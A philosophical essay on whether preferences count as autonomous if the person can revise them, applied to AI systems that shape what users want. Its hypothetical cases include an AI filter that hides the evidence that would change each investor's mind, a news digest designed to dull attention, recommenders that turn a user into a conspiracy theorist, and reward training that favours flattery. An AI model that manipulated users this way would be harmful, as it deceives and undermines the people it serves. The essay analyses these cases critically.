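The most reasonable interpretation of Weimer is that evidence counts as already taken into account only if the person once considered it soundly. Suppose a religious sect drills its members in replies to every common criticism. When a member later hears one of these criticisms, he recognizes it and has an answer ready. But if he learned the answer by repetition and never weighed the criticism, his familiarity with it should not excuse him from considering it now. An outsider who wants to test the member's ability to revise his faith would do better to raise an objection that the sect did not prepare him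 for.

### Why revisable does not mean reversible

A revisable preference differs from one that changes easily. A preference is reversible if it would return to its earlier state when circumstances returned to theirs. For example, Peter's attitude to competing might change back if he returned to his old job.

In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) treats this kind of reversal as evidence against autonomy. He examines adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks how to distinguish this process from learning, because in both cases a person's preferences change after her situation does.

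Elster discusses a farm laborer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city, and comes to prefer the city. The laborer may have learned what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. Elster suggests imagining that the man moves back. If his old preference returns simply because he is in the countryside again, he had only adapted. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something.

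Elster thinks reversal is the most useful sign of adaptation in cases like the laborer's, though not a perfect test. Some addictions are irreversible, so a preference can be permanent without resulting from learning. A learned preference can also change back, for example when the person learns more.

He also tentatively proposes a formal condition for autonomous preferences. If a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when one set of options is available, she should not strictly prefer *y* to *x* when a different set is available. She may become indifferent between them, or form a preference where she was indifferent before. Elster's example of a violation is a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once he is in the camp and cannot be free, he comes to prefer being a guard both to being a prisoner and to being free. Losing the option of freedom gives him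 no reason to reverse his ranking of guard and prisoner.

Elster's condition works best when changes in a person's options don't come with new information, but they often do. A laborer who moves to the city might meet engineers and conclude that he was wrong to dislike mechanized farming. His ranking of ways to farm would then reverse for a good reason, yet he would violate the condition.

The fox shows how the ability to revise differs from mere reversal. Suppose someone lowers the vine, and the fox at once finds grapes delicious again without having tasted one. His preference is reversible, but he has not corrected it, because he has learned nothing about grapes. Now suppose the vine stays out of reach, but a ripe grape falls to the ground. If the fox eats it and admits that the grapes are sweet, he has revised his opinion for a reason. A preference can also be revisable without being reversible.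 A woman who learns to love the theater in the city may still love it after she returns to the farm, yet be able to give it up if she comes to find plays shallow.

Elster says that he cannot define autonomy. In his 1983 book, he treats autonomous desires as those that remain after excluding adaptive preferences and other products of irrational processes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we can't explain why those processes are bad for autonomy without knowing what it is. He proposes that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Covert influence prevents this. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only so long as she doesn't know that it does.

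The fox's opinion of the grapes has a covert explanation in this sense. If he realized that he thought them sour only because they were out of reach, he would have to find another reason or give up the opinion. By contrast, someone who knows she cannot afford to travel, and deliberately cultivates an interest in local history, can know exactly why her preferences are changing. Elster calls this character planning, and Colburn agrees with him that it can be compatible with autonomy.

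Covert influence directly affects the ability to notice reasons. The true source of the fox's opinion is a very good reason for him to reconsider it, and covert influence hides that source from him. But it need not hide every reason, as the fallen grape shows. Someone with an adaptive preference may therefore be able to revise it in response to some kinds of evidence but not others.

Elster also points out that if someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, a lack of alternatives cannot have made her want it. However, having alternatives is different from being able to consider them. The second addict had rehabilitation programs available but never considered them. A prisoner with no choice about where to live may still be able to examine his belief that city life is best and change his mind.

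Elster considers a systematic policy of letting people try other ways of life without committing themselves, so that they can form better-informed preferences. But he suspects that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have "less substance as persons", even though they would know more when they chose where to live. Weimer's condition avoids much of this problem because it does not require people to keep experimenting. A farmer who has never lived in a city can prefer the countryside autonomously, as long as he would notice a good reason to reconsider and could act on it.

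## How a manipulated preference can pass the test

Weimer's condition explains what goes wrong when someone loses control of a preference that was once her own, but it gives much less protection against a preference that someone else planted. A manipulator can make a planted preference last without damaging his victim's ability to notice reasons, judge them and act on them. He can give her the standards she judges by, keep the important reasons away from her, or get her own thinking to strengthen the preference.

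### When the planted value becomes the standard

Shoemaker (2003), in *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, claims that victims of mind control cannot critically examine or change the attitudes implanted in them. If this is right, a forward-looking test will identify every such victim without considering the past. As Weimer reports the argument, someone who lacks this ability is not an agent, so she cannot be autonomous.

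Weimer answers that a controller can leave the victim's ability to revise her preferences in place and make the implanted value the starting point of her reflection. Autonomy may require some capacity for self-reflection, but a realistic threshold cannot be very demanding, and the victim may well meet it. Weimer thinks this happens to Beth, the philosopher whose dean hired brainwashers.

Suppose Beth reviews her life at the end of term. She decides to give up piano lessons because they take six hours a week from philosophy, and to see more of a colleague because he criticizes her drafts so well. These are real judgments, and she changes her habits accordingly. Then she asks whether philosophy deserves so much of her time. To answer, she has to know how much other things matter. Since the brainwashing, she has judged that mainly by what they contribute to philosophy, so philosophy compares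 well with them.

Beth has not made a mistake in reasoning. Her psychological twin Ann would reach the same conclusion in the same way, so a test of how well they reason cannot distinguish them. Weimer's condition requires Beth to review her zeal when evidence calls for it, but it does not specify the standards for deciding when it does. Hardly anything calls for a review by Beth's own standards. Her neglected friendships might be a reason for one under some more objective standard, but Ann's neglected friendships would then be a reason for her to review her zeal too.

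A standard can have this effect without a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a violent husband. She found the abuse painful and thought it bad, but believed that a wife who depends on her husband has to endure such things. The abuse was a very good reason to leave, and Vasanti noticed it and did not play it down, but her belief about what a wife should expect kept her from counting it against the marriage.

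### Standards that came from somewhere else

A defender of the forward-looking test could require independent standards, meaning at least one standard that did not come from the planted value and could count against it. Beth might still care about honesty for its own sake, for example. If she noticed she had begun lying to her friends to get back to her desk, she would have a reason to reconsider that did not depend on philosophy.

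It is difficult to say what makes a standard independent. The obvious answer is that the brainwashers did not install it, and Mele's compulsion condition already has a rule of this kind for supporting attitudes that a manipulator has planted. But applying such a rule means finding out where Beth's standards came from. The judgment then depends on history again, now the history of both her standards and the preference they support.

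A defender who wants to avoid appealing to history could say instead that a standard is independent of philosophy if Beth would keep it after losing interest in philosophy. This definition depends only on her present psychology, but it gives the wrong result in some cases. A manipulator could install both a love of philosophy and a separate contempt for idleness, and Beth would then pass the test by using one planted value to approve of the other. Someone who had freely built her life around philosophy over thirty years might fail, because few of her values would be independent of it.

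Other people could also provide the standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea Westlund thinks a woman's commitment to norms that keep her subordinate can be authentic, provided she has to answer to other people for it. If Beth had to answer to her friends, they could ask questions she would never think to ask herself. This repair doesn't require knowing her history, and it makes a planted value more likely to be examined. But Beth could defend philosophy as well as Ann could. Her friends' questions would ensure that she heard the case against her zeal, but she might still keep it. That may be all a forward-looking test should demand. Anyone still certain that Beth's zeal is not hers has to consider where her standards came from.

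### A filter for a hundred savers

A manipulator can also leave a person's standards alone and control the evidence she applies them to. Suppose an investment company uses subliminal messages to make 100 people want to keep their savings in its fund. It also runs an AI system that selects the news, messages and search results they see. The system predicts which piece of evidence would make each person reconsider. One woman would reconsider if she learned how much the fund charges, and her neighbor would if he heard that his cousin had lost money in it. For each person, the system blocks that one item and changes nothing else.

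Suppose the decisive item would ordinarily have reached 60 of the 100 people over a year, and each of the 60 would have weighed it soundly and moved her money. The system stops 55 of these items and misses five, so at the end of the year five people have left the fund and 95 remain. Without the system, 40 would have remained.

All 100 people could revise their preference throughout the year. Each would have noticed the decisive item, judged it soundly, and acted on her judgment. They all satisfy Weimer's condition, because it requires a response only to evidence that becomes available. If an inspector showed each customer her decisive item, every one of them would reconsider. He might then report that the company's customers were able to change their minds, and the five who had left would seem to confirm it. His report would be true, but it would be a mistake to infer that the other 95 had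 stayed because they had considered the matter.

### Ability, opportunity and exercise

An argument about moral responsibility helps explain what the inspector missed. It challenges the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, considers situations in which something guarantees a person's choice without helping to bring it about. In the standard example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will intervene if Jones is about to choose differently. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt concludes that Jones may well be responsible for what he did, even if he could not have done anything else.

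Black is a "counterfactual intervener", someone who would have interfered if things had gone differently. The filter plays the same role for the 40 customers whose decisive item was never on its way to them. The company caused their wish, but the filter did nothing to preserve it. The 55 customers whose decisive item the filter removed still have the wish partly because of that removal. A test that depends only on ability gives the same result for both groups.

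Philosophers disagree about whether Black takes away Jones's ability to choose otherwise. Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, lets readers begin with a Jones who could have done otherwise on whatever account of that ability they favor. Jones does not obviously lose the ability just because Black is watching. Some philosophers say that Black only masks it. A mask prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. For example, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, but it won't break if it falls.

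The investment company's filter works differently from foam, because it resembles putting the glass on a high shelf where nobody will knock it over. A system that masked the customers' ability would let the evidence through and then interrupt them with messages whenever they tried to think about it. In both cases the ability survives, so it helps to separate three things:

- **Ability** is what a person would do if the evidence reached her and nothing interfered. All 100 customers have it.
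- **Opportunity** requires that the evidence reach her in conditions that allow her to use the ability. Only five customers had it during the year.
- **Exercise** is her actually considering the evidence and coming to a judgment. The same five customers did so.

The timing of an intervention can also matter. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the objection that Frankfurt's cases leave Jones a "flicker" of freedom, since he could at least have given the sign that would make Black intervene. Frankfurt answers that such a sign comes before any decision and is too slight to matter morally. The customers lack even this flicker if the system reacts only to evidence on its way to them. But suppose the system waits until a customer types a question about the fund's fees and then hides the answer. She has begun to reconsider by herself, and the system has stopped her partway.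 This interferes with her use of her ability to revise her preference, though it does not affect the ability itself.

### A real chance of meeting contrary evidence

The natural fix is to require opportunity as well as ability, so that a person must have a real chance of encountering any evidence that would make her reconsider. The filter cuts a randomly chosen customer's chance of encountering her decisive item during the year from 60% to 5%. With this requirement, we can identify the problem with the company's conduct even without knowing how the customers acquired their wish.

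The requirement has to concern evidence that would change the particular person's mind. Otherwise the company could meet it by showing each customer ten criticisms of the fund every month, all of which the system predicted she would dismiss. Her reading would look balanced. The criticisms might even protect the preference, because a thoughtful person who never heard anything against her investments would eventually wonder why.

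It is also hard to say how good the chance must be. A shepherd in a remote valley may have less than a 5% chance of ever hearing the argument that would make him want another life. Weimer's alchemist had no chance of learning modern chemistry. It would be harsh to conclude that their preferences are not their own. But if the shepherd and the alchemist pass and the customers fail, the relevant difference must be that someone kept evidence from the customers to stop them from changing their minds.

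That is a fact about causes, so history still matters. The relevant history is why the evidence that might have changed the customers' minds never reached them, not how their preference began. The verdict would be the same if they had picked the fund after careful research and the company had started filtering their news later. A defender of the forward-looking test can accept this and still claim that a bad origin does not permanently disqualify a preference, but she can no longer say that only the person's present abilities matter.

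### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of her choice for one she rejected. Experiments on it suggest that a planted preference can sometimes become stronger rather than weaker when its owner has the relevant question in front of her, has time to think, and has to explain her view.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the count included people who reported noticing later. They explained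 the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. They sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their original reasons.

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated current controversies. When a participant turned back to the first page, a glued slip of paper had come off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that it should.

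The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three independent raters read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when they held a strong opinion on the question, but they still missed almost a third even when they had marked the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals.

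### Political attitudes a week later

These experiments do not show that anyone acquired a lasting preference, and with faces the effect may be brief. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that a change in liking for swapped faces had disappeared within a week in an earlier study, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). Strandberg and colleagues wanted to know whether changes in political attitudes would last longer.

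They ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, most of them young adults. Each participant used a tablet to rate 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement was that control of Swedish elementary schools should return from local councils to the state. The software then moved two of the participant's answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter went over four answers with the participant, including those two. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Participants in both groups could press a button to change an answer. They all rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

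Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A week later, they were still on the new side of the scale for 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second. They also changed sides on unaltered answers, but only 12% and 17% of the time. Unlike most experiments on persuasion by chatbots, these gave participants no arguments for the new position.

When people accepted an altered answer, their views moved further towards it if they had also explained it than if they had only confirmed it. The shift was about 50% larger a few minutes later and almost twice as large after a week. In the second experiment, even some people who corrected an altered answer moved slightly towards it if they had spent longer on it first. The researchers suspect that these people had started to argue for the false answer before realizing that it was wrong.

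This is some evidence that giving reasons strengthens a planted attitude, but the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable, because people decided whether to accept an answer during the same conversation in which they explained it. Those who had to explain their answers caught slightly more alterations, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no reliable difference to how far attitudes moved. Asking for reasons may help some people spot a false record and make others more attached to it.

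Reasoning skill gave similarly limited protection. In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking caught more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not. Once people had accepted an altered answer, however, the researchers found no sign that analytical skill reduced the shift in their views. Skills like those Meyers describes may therefore help most while a person can still notice that something is wrong.

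### Whether people really fail to notice

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) questions whether people in such experiments are blind to the swaps. The researchers asked 64 people to choose between pictures on a computer and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants often said nothing at the time but could identify the swapped choices afterwards. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, even if they did not mention it. The researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed that the false outcomes were part of the experiment.

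The estimate ranged from 83% for color photographs to 29% for faces. It also relies on what people recalled after the experimenters had told them about the swaps. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Still, the results give a good reason to doubt that everyone who stays silent has been fooled.

Their criticism does less to explain why political attitudes had moved a week later. Someone might defend a false answer out of politeness towards the experimenter, but politeness is a poor explanation for her giving a similar answer on paper days later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of a choice may change their minds when they see the alternative, and later forget what they first thought. This fits Strandberg and colleagues' finding that people were less confident about the answers whose alteration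 they accepted. The effect may mostly involve weak preferences that a false record can easily change.

People's judgments of AI systems may be especially easy to alter in this way because they are often about unfamiliar text. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to make such choices and secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps. Wu accepts that some may have noticed without objecting, but points out that their silence would have the same effect on the training data.

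### Reflection with a true record

Strandberg and colleagues deny that their participants were irrational. It is reasonable for a person to take her own survey answer into account, since it is normally good evidence of what she thinks. A defender of the forward-looking test might add that the participants could still revise their views. They had a button for changing their answers, and a week later more than half of the accepted answers were back on their original side.

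The experiments are troubling for the test because the participants could correct the false answer and had an opportunity to do so, and those who explained their answers also did some thinking. Requiring actual reflection, as Valdman does, would not necessarily exclude the planted attitudes and could make them seem better qualified.

The defender can reply that this was poor reflection, because the experimenter asked people only why they held the view in front of them. Proper reflection would include looking for reasons against it. The test could require this without considering the preference's history, and doing so might well reduce the effect, but none of these experiments tested it. It may also not be enough when the reasons are evenly balanced. Someone who finds good arguments both for and against state control of schools may decide by relying on what she believes she has always thought.

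A better repair is to give the participant a true record by telling her that the software moved her answer, and then to ask her to rate the statement again. If she goes back to her original view, the new one depended on the deception. If she keeps the new view because she now finds the arguments for it convincing, she has some claim to have made it her own. Strandberg and colleagues told their participants the truth only after the final ratings, so their results do not show how many would have kept their new views.

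Like Christman's later test, this repair gives the person their history as information instead of letting that history settle the verdict directly. It has the same weakness, since a strong enough planted devotion could survive the disclosure. That is a serious problem in Beth's case but less so for a mild opinion about schools. In practice, the repair also requires someone to have kept the true record, as the researchers did by storing the original answers. If an AI assistant held the only record of a user's earlier views and misreported it to her, she could check the report only against her memory.

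## Revisability as a requirement on AI systems

An AI assistant can influence a user's preferences even without misreporting her earlier views. It often selects what she reads and which options she compares, so it may change what she wants even if nobody intends it to. Philosophers' tests mostly apply to preferences that someone already has, but a developer needs a rule for the system that might change them, and must choose it before knowing who the users will be or what they will want.

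### Three people who come to love jazz

In 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann argued that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her "values" are preferences in the broad sense used here. She thinks legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good. A change in a person's values also changes the standards by which she would judge the result, so it is unclear which standards to use.

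Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert his friend enjoys, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he appreciates jazz as deeply as she does. Like Callard's music student, he acts for the sake of a value he has not yet acquired. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, software that selects what a platform shows each user, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

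Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Ammann explains the difference by how much each person determined the process, and whether they could still "course-correct" it by slowing, halting or redirecting it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, the company's profits influenced what Finley saw, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. But Finley kept much more control than Elsa did.

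The ability to course-correct resembles revisability, but it applies while the change is happening. Beth never had a chance to slow or stop her brainwashing, so her change is illegitimate on Ammann's account even if she can now revise her new preferences as well as anyone. Similarly, if an AI system changed what a user wanted before she could notice, offering to change her back would not make the original change legitimate.

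This requirement can also rule out changes that people have good reason to want. For example, someone might choose a course of treatment that is dangerous to interrupt. Ammann takes this kind of objection seriously and admits that her criterion would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepts such drawbacks because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

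Ammann calls her account a starting point, and Finley's case shows that her account leaves open whether a person must start the process that changes their preferences or only be able to stop it. If the ability to stop is enough, a recommender system with an obvious off switch can change people's preferences legitimately. If the person also has to start the process, few recommendations will qualify as legitimate, and much of what parents and teachers do won't qualify either.

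### How AI can prevent legitimate change

Ammann's second danger is that AI could prevent people from making legitimate changes to their values. A system can do this without planting new values in anyone. She bases her explanation on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit, simplified statements of what people value gradually replace the richer values behind them.

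The process begins with attention, because people notice what they care about. Someone who values curiosity, for example, tends to notice it in others. A precise measure of a value focuses attention on what the measure includes. A student who judges her education by her grades will pay less attention to wisdom or civic duty, which grades hardly reflect. This also makes her less likely to discover that her measure leaves out something important. Ammann describes this as damage to people's "error metabolism", William Wimsatt's term for their ability to notice mistakes and learn from them.

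She expects AI to strengthen this effect because it can apply a fixed measure more thoroughly and in more areas of life. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applications by the company's existing criteria. A human recruiter might come across an unusual applicant and realize that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities. The system will pass over such applicants more reliably than a recruiter would, so nobody at the company will learn from them. Similarly, an assistant that recommends hobbies that match a user's current tastes could keep him from finding one that would have changed them.

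Value collapse mainly affects a person's ability to notice reasons, the first of the three abilities that Weimer's condition requires. It can also keep reasons from reaching her, as the investment company's filter did, though nobody has to hide them. The hobbyist would pass a test that measured only how he responds to the evidence he encounters.

Ammann does not think that stating values explicitly always has this effect, and she grants that measures such as grades allow useful comparisons. She also thinks AI could help people develop their values. Her argument is most convincing for systems that rank options by a fixed score. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because a user can ask for a hobby unlike anything he has tried, though he has to think of asking.

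### Reward functions that a system can change

Engineers who want to prevent either danger need a way to represent preferences that change. They often train a system to maximize a reward function, which assigns a number to the results of its actions, and treat this function as a fixed description of what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts:

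- a set of states of the world, *s*;
- a set of cognitive states of the user, *θ*, which include her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations;
- a set of actions, *a*, that the system can take;
- a transition rule, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the user;
- a reward function for each cognitive state, so that the user may evaluate the same event differently after she has changed.

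The transition rule lets the system's action change the standard by which the user will judge its later actions. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob in his natural state never wants to see such content, but once he believes in conspiracies, he always wants to see it. No policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by both standards.

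Suppose the system scores each action by what Bob wants at that moment. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because he does not yet want it, and each later one scores +100. After two videos the total is zero, and after three it is +100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

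Other standards also cause problems. If the system uses Bob's final preferences, it has even more reason to change them, since his original objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the common method of training chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers, which may reward flattery. If the system always uses the user's initial preferences, it may prevent her from changing. For example, if a man initially endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on those preferences might keep encouraging the patterns, even though he would have come to question them. This is a version of Ammann's second danger, and developers might cause it by choosing an objective meant to avoid the first.

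Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious, which they call ParetoUD, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the user could come to have. It then selects a permitted policy for which any permitted alternative that is better by one standard is worse by another. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

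Carroll and colleagues also say that a system influences a user's preferences if the probabilities of how those preferences develop differ from what they would have been had the system done nothing. This definition covers both Daniel's friend and Elsa's cult because it depends only on whether a change occurred. The researchers recognize this difficulty and point out that a different story about Bob, with exactly the same mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable.

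Among other things, the model omits the difference between reversing a preference and revising it. Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracies is reversible because he returns to his natural state if the system stops showing them to him, but the model does not represent whether he examined the theories and found them false. His reward functions also cannot directly express a view about how he changes, such as being willing to change his mind after a fair argument but not after a campaign of flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such "meta-preferences" to give a better account of legitimacy and personal autonomy.

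### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up this suggestion. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should try to govern that influence rather than eliminate it. In their model, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, using only policies that satisfy several constraints on how it may change her. They call these constraints meta-preferences, although the designers choose them and a particular user might not share them.

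The model has separate variables for the person's preferences, *θ*, and her beliefs, *b*. Her preferences have several layers, from passing wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and abstract values. The model also distinguishes the system's actions from the way its designers present information and options, since either can influence her. The five constraints, with some notation simplified, are:

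1. **Inner coherence.** Let D(t) measure how much her layers of preference disagree at time *t*, as when her wish for a higher income conflicts with the family life it was meant to support. The weighted sum Σ γᵗD(t) must not exceed a limit. The factor γ is at most 1, and a smaller γ gives later conflicts less weight.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** Her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end, must stay within a limit.
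3. **Bounded influence.** The system may move her preferences only so far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** For each factual belief that affects her preferences, the expected error must not increase from one step to the next, so E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ). Moral disagreement does not count as error.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system's estimate of what she wants, the more it should favor policies that preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future.

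The third constraint is the most exact. If π is the system's policy and π₀ is the baseline policy, the divergence at time *t* is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where *d* measures the distance between the preferences we would expect her to have under each policy. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a second limit, δ. Kanwal and Tran introduce δ to restrict the speed of change, but their formula compares her with the baseline at the same moment and not with herself a moment earlier. It therefore permits a sudden change smaller than δ and forbids a larger change however slowly it happens.

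None of the first four constraints requires that a person be able to revise her preferences. Beth's new values fit together well, and she endorses them by the standards the brainwashers gave her, so her case could satisfy the first two constraints for the same reason it satisfies Frankfurt's test. The limit on inner conflict could even discourage revision. If an assistant points out that a user's long hours are damaging the family life she is working to support, her measured conflict may rise before she resolves it.

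The fifth constraint comes closest to protecting revisability. Kanwal and Tran warn against narrowing a person's "evaluative or epistemic flexibility" while her true objectives remain uncertain. But they give no formula for this constraint, and it matters most when the system is unsure what she wants. A successfully planted preference may be stable, coherent and easy to predict, so the system could grow more confident in its estimate of what she wants. It would then have less reason to protect her ability to give the preference up.

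### A large influence and a small one

An example with invented numbers shows how a limit on influence differs from a requirement of revisability. Suppose we score how strongly a woman wants to live without a car, from 0 to 1. Without an assistant, her score would stay at 0.30 for ten periods. Assistant A discusses the pros and cons with her and suggests that she try a month without a car. Her score rises by 0.04 each period, reaching 0.70 after ten.

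Assistant B hardly mentions the subject, and her wish grows by only 0.005 each period, to 0.35. But B puts any news that might make her reconsider, such as the closure of her bus route, into a daily digest so repetitive that she learns to skim it. The news still reaches her, but she rarely notices that it matters to her.

If *d* is the difference between two scores, the summed divergence is 0.04 + 0.08 + … + 0.40 = 2.2 under A and 0.005 + 0.010 + … + 0.05 = 0.275 under B. If she gets a good reason to give up her wish, her chance of doing so is the chance that she notices the reason, times the chance that she then judges it soundly, times the chance that she then carries out her judgment.

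| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Final strength of the wish | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Summed divergence from the baseline | 2.2 | 0.275 |
| Chance of noticing the reason | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of judging it soundly | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of carrying out the judgment | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of revising the wish | 0.648 | 0.072 |

An influence budget of 1.0 permits B and rejects A. A rule that her chance of revising must be at least 0.5 permits A and rejects B. The problem with B is that it makes her preference much harder to correct, and the budget misses this because B changes what she wants very little.

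The revisability rule also fails in some cases. Suppose a third assistant raises her wish to 0.70 with subliminal messages and leaves all three abilities as they are under A. This assistant passes the revisability rule, just as A does, and fails only the budget. Applying both rules would exclude the subliminal messages and the digest, but it would also forbid A's open discussion. Neither rule distinguishes persuading her with reasons from bypassing her judgment.

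Changing the baseline can help. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it might be what a human tutor would do. Suppose a good human adviser would have raised the woman's wish to 0.65 in equal steps. Against that baseline, A's summed divergence is 0.275 and B's is 1.65. A is now within the budget of 1.0 and B is over it, although neither assistant has changed its behavior. This seems a better result, but it depends on having already decided that the adviser's influence would be acceptable.

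The number of periods measured also matters, because the sum counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. If the woman's wish stayed at 0.35 for another fifteen periods after B's influence ended, and the baseline stayed flat, the sum would rise to 1.025 and exceed the budget. A sudden jump to 0.70 in the tenth period alone would add only 0.40. Unless δ was small enough to prevent it, a manipulator could stay within the budget by waiting until just before the final measurement to act.

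A revisability score would be hard to design as well. A tester who asked the woman directly about the closed bus route would be misled in the same way as the investment company's inspector, so he would have to observe her in the conditions B creates. The score should also fall if she changes her mind without good reason. Otherwise an assistant could raise the score by making her so suggestible that she gave up any preference someone objected to.

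### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The companies that build the leading chatbots state their requirements in words. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a long statement of the character and behavior it wants. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account.

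They also want Claude to avoid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. This is close to Mele's idea of bypassing, and it concerns how an influence works, regardless of whether the person can undo its effects later. They add that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. The subliminal assistant would fail both tests, and so might B, whose digest works only if the woman does not realize what it does to her attention.

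Askell and colleagues' view of trust comes closer to a requirement of revisability. People can reasonably depend on an encyclopedia or a doctor without checking every claim. On this view, they can depend on AI in the same way if it is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. A user would then have to trust Claude less if she got evidence that it was often wrong.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), included a commitment not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. It also discouraged behavior that might foster emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI has since replaced that version, and in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) it reorganized the guidance around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model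 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

This aim is more forward-looking than Anthropic's standard for reliance, which, like Christman's test, depends on what a person would accept on reflection. Suppose a man lets an assistant write all his letters and gradually loses the ability to write them himself. If he would be content with this after thinking it over, his reliance meets Anthropic's standard. An assistant that aimed to strengthen his ability to act for himself would have some reason to keep him in practice. But OpenAI also wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, and he intends to stop writing letters himself.

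If the assistant has influenced what the user would accept on reflection, Anthropic's standard faces the same difficulty as Christman's. Anthropic's separate rule against manipulation helps only if the influence was manipulative. It may not have been, because the user may have stopped caring about writing simply because the assistant was so convenient.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of OpenAI's document line by line and considers the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The letter writer's case is difficult because what he wants conflicts with what would keep him capable.

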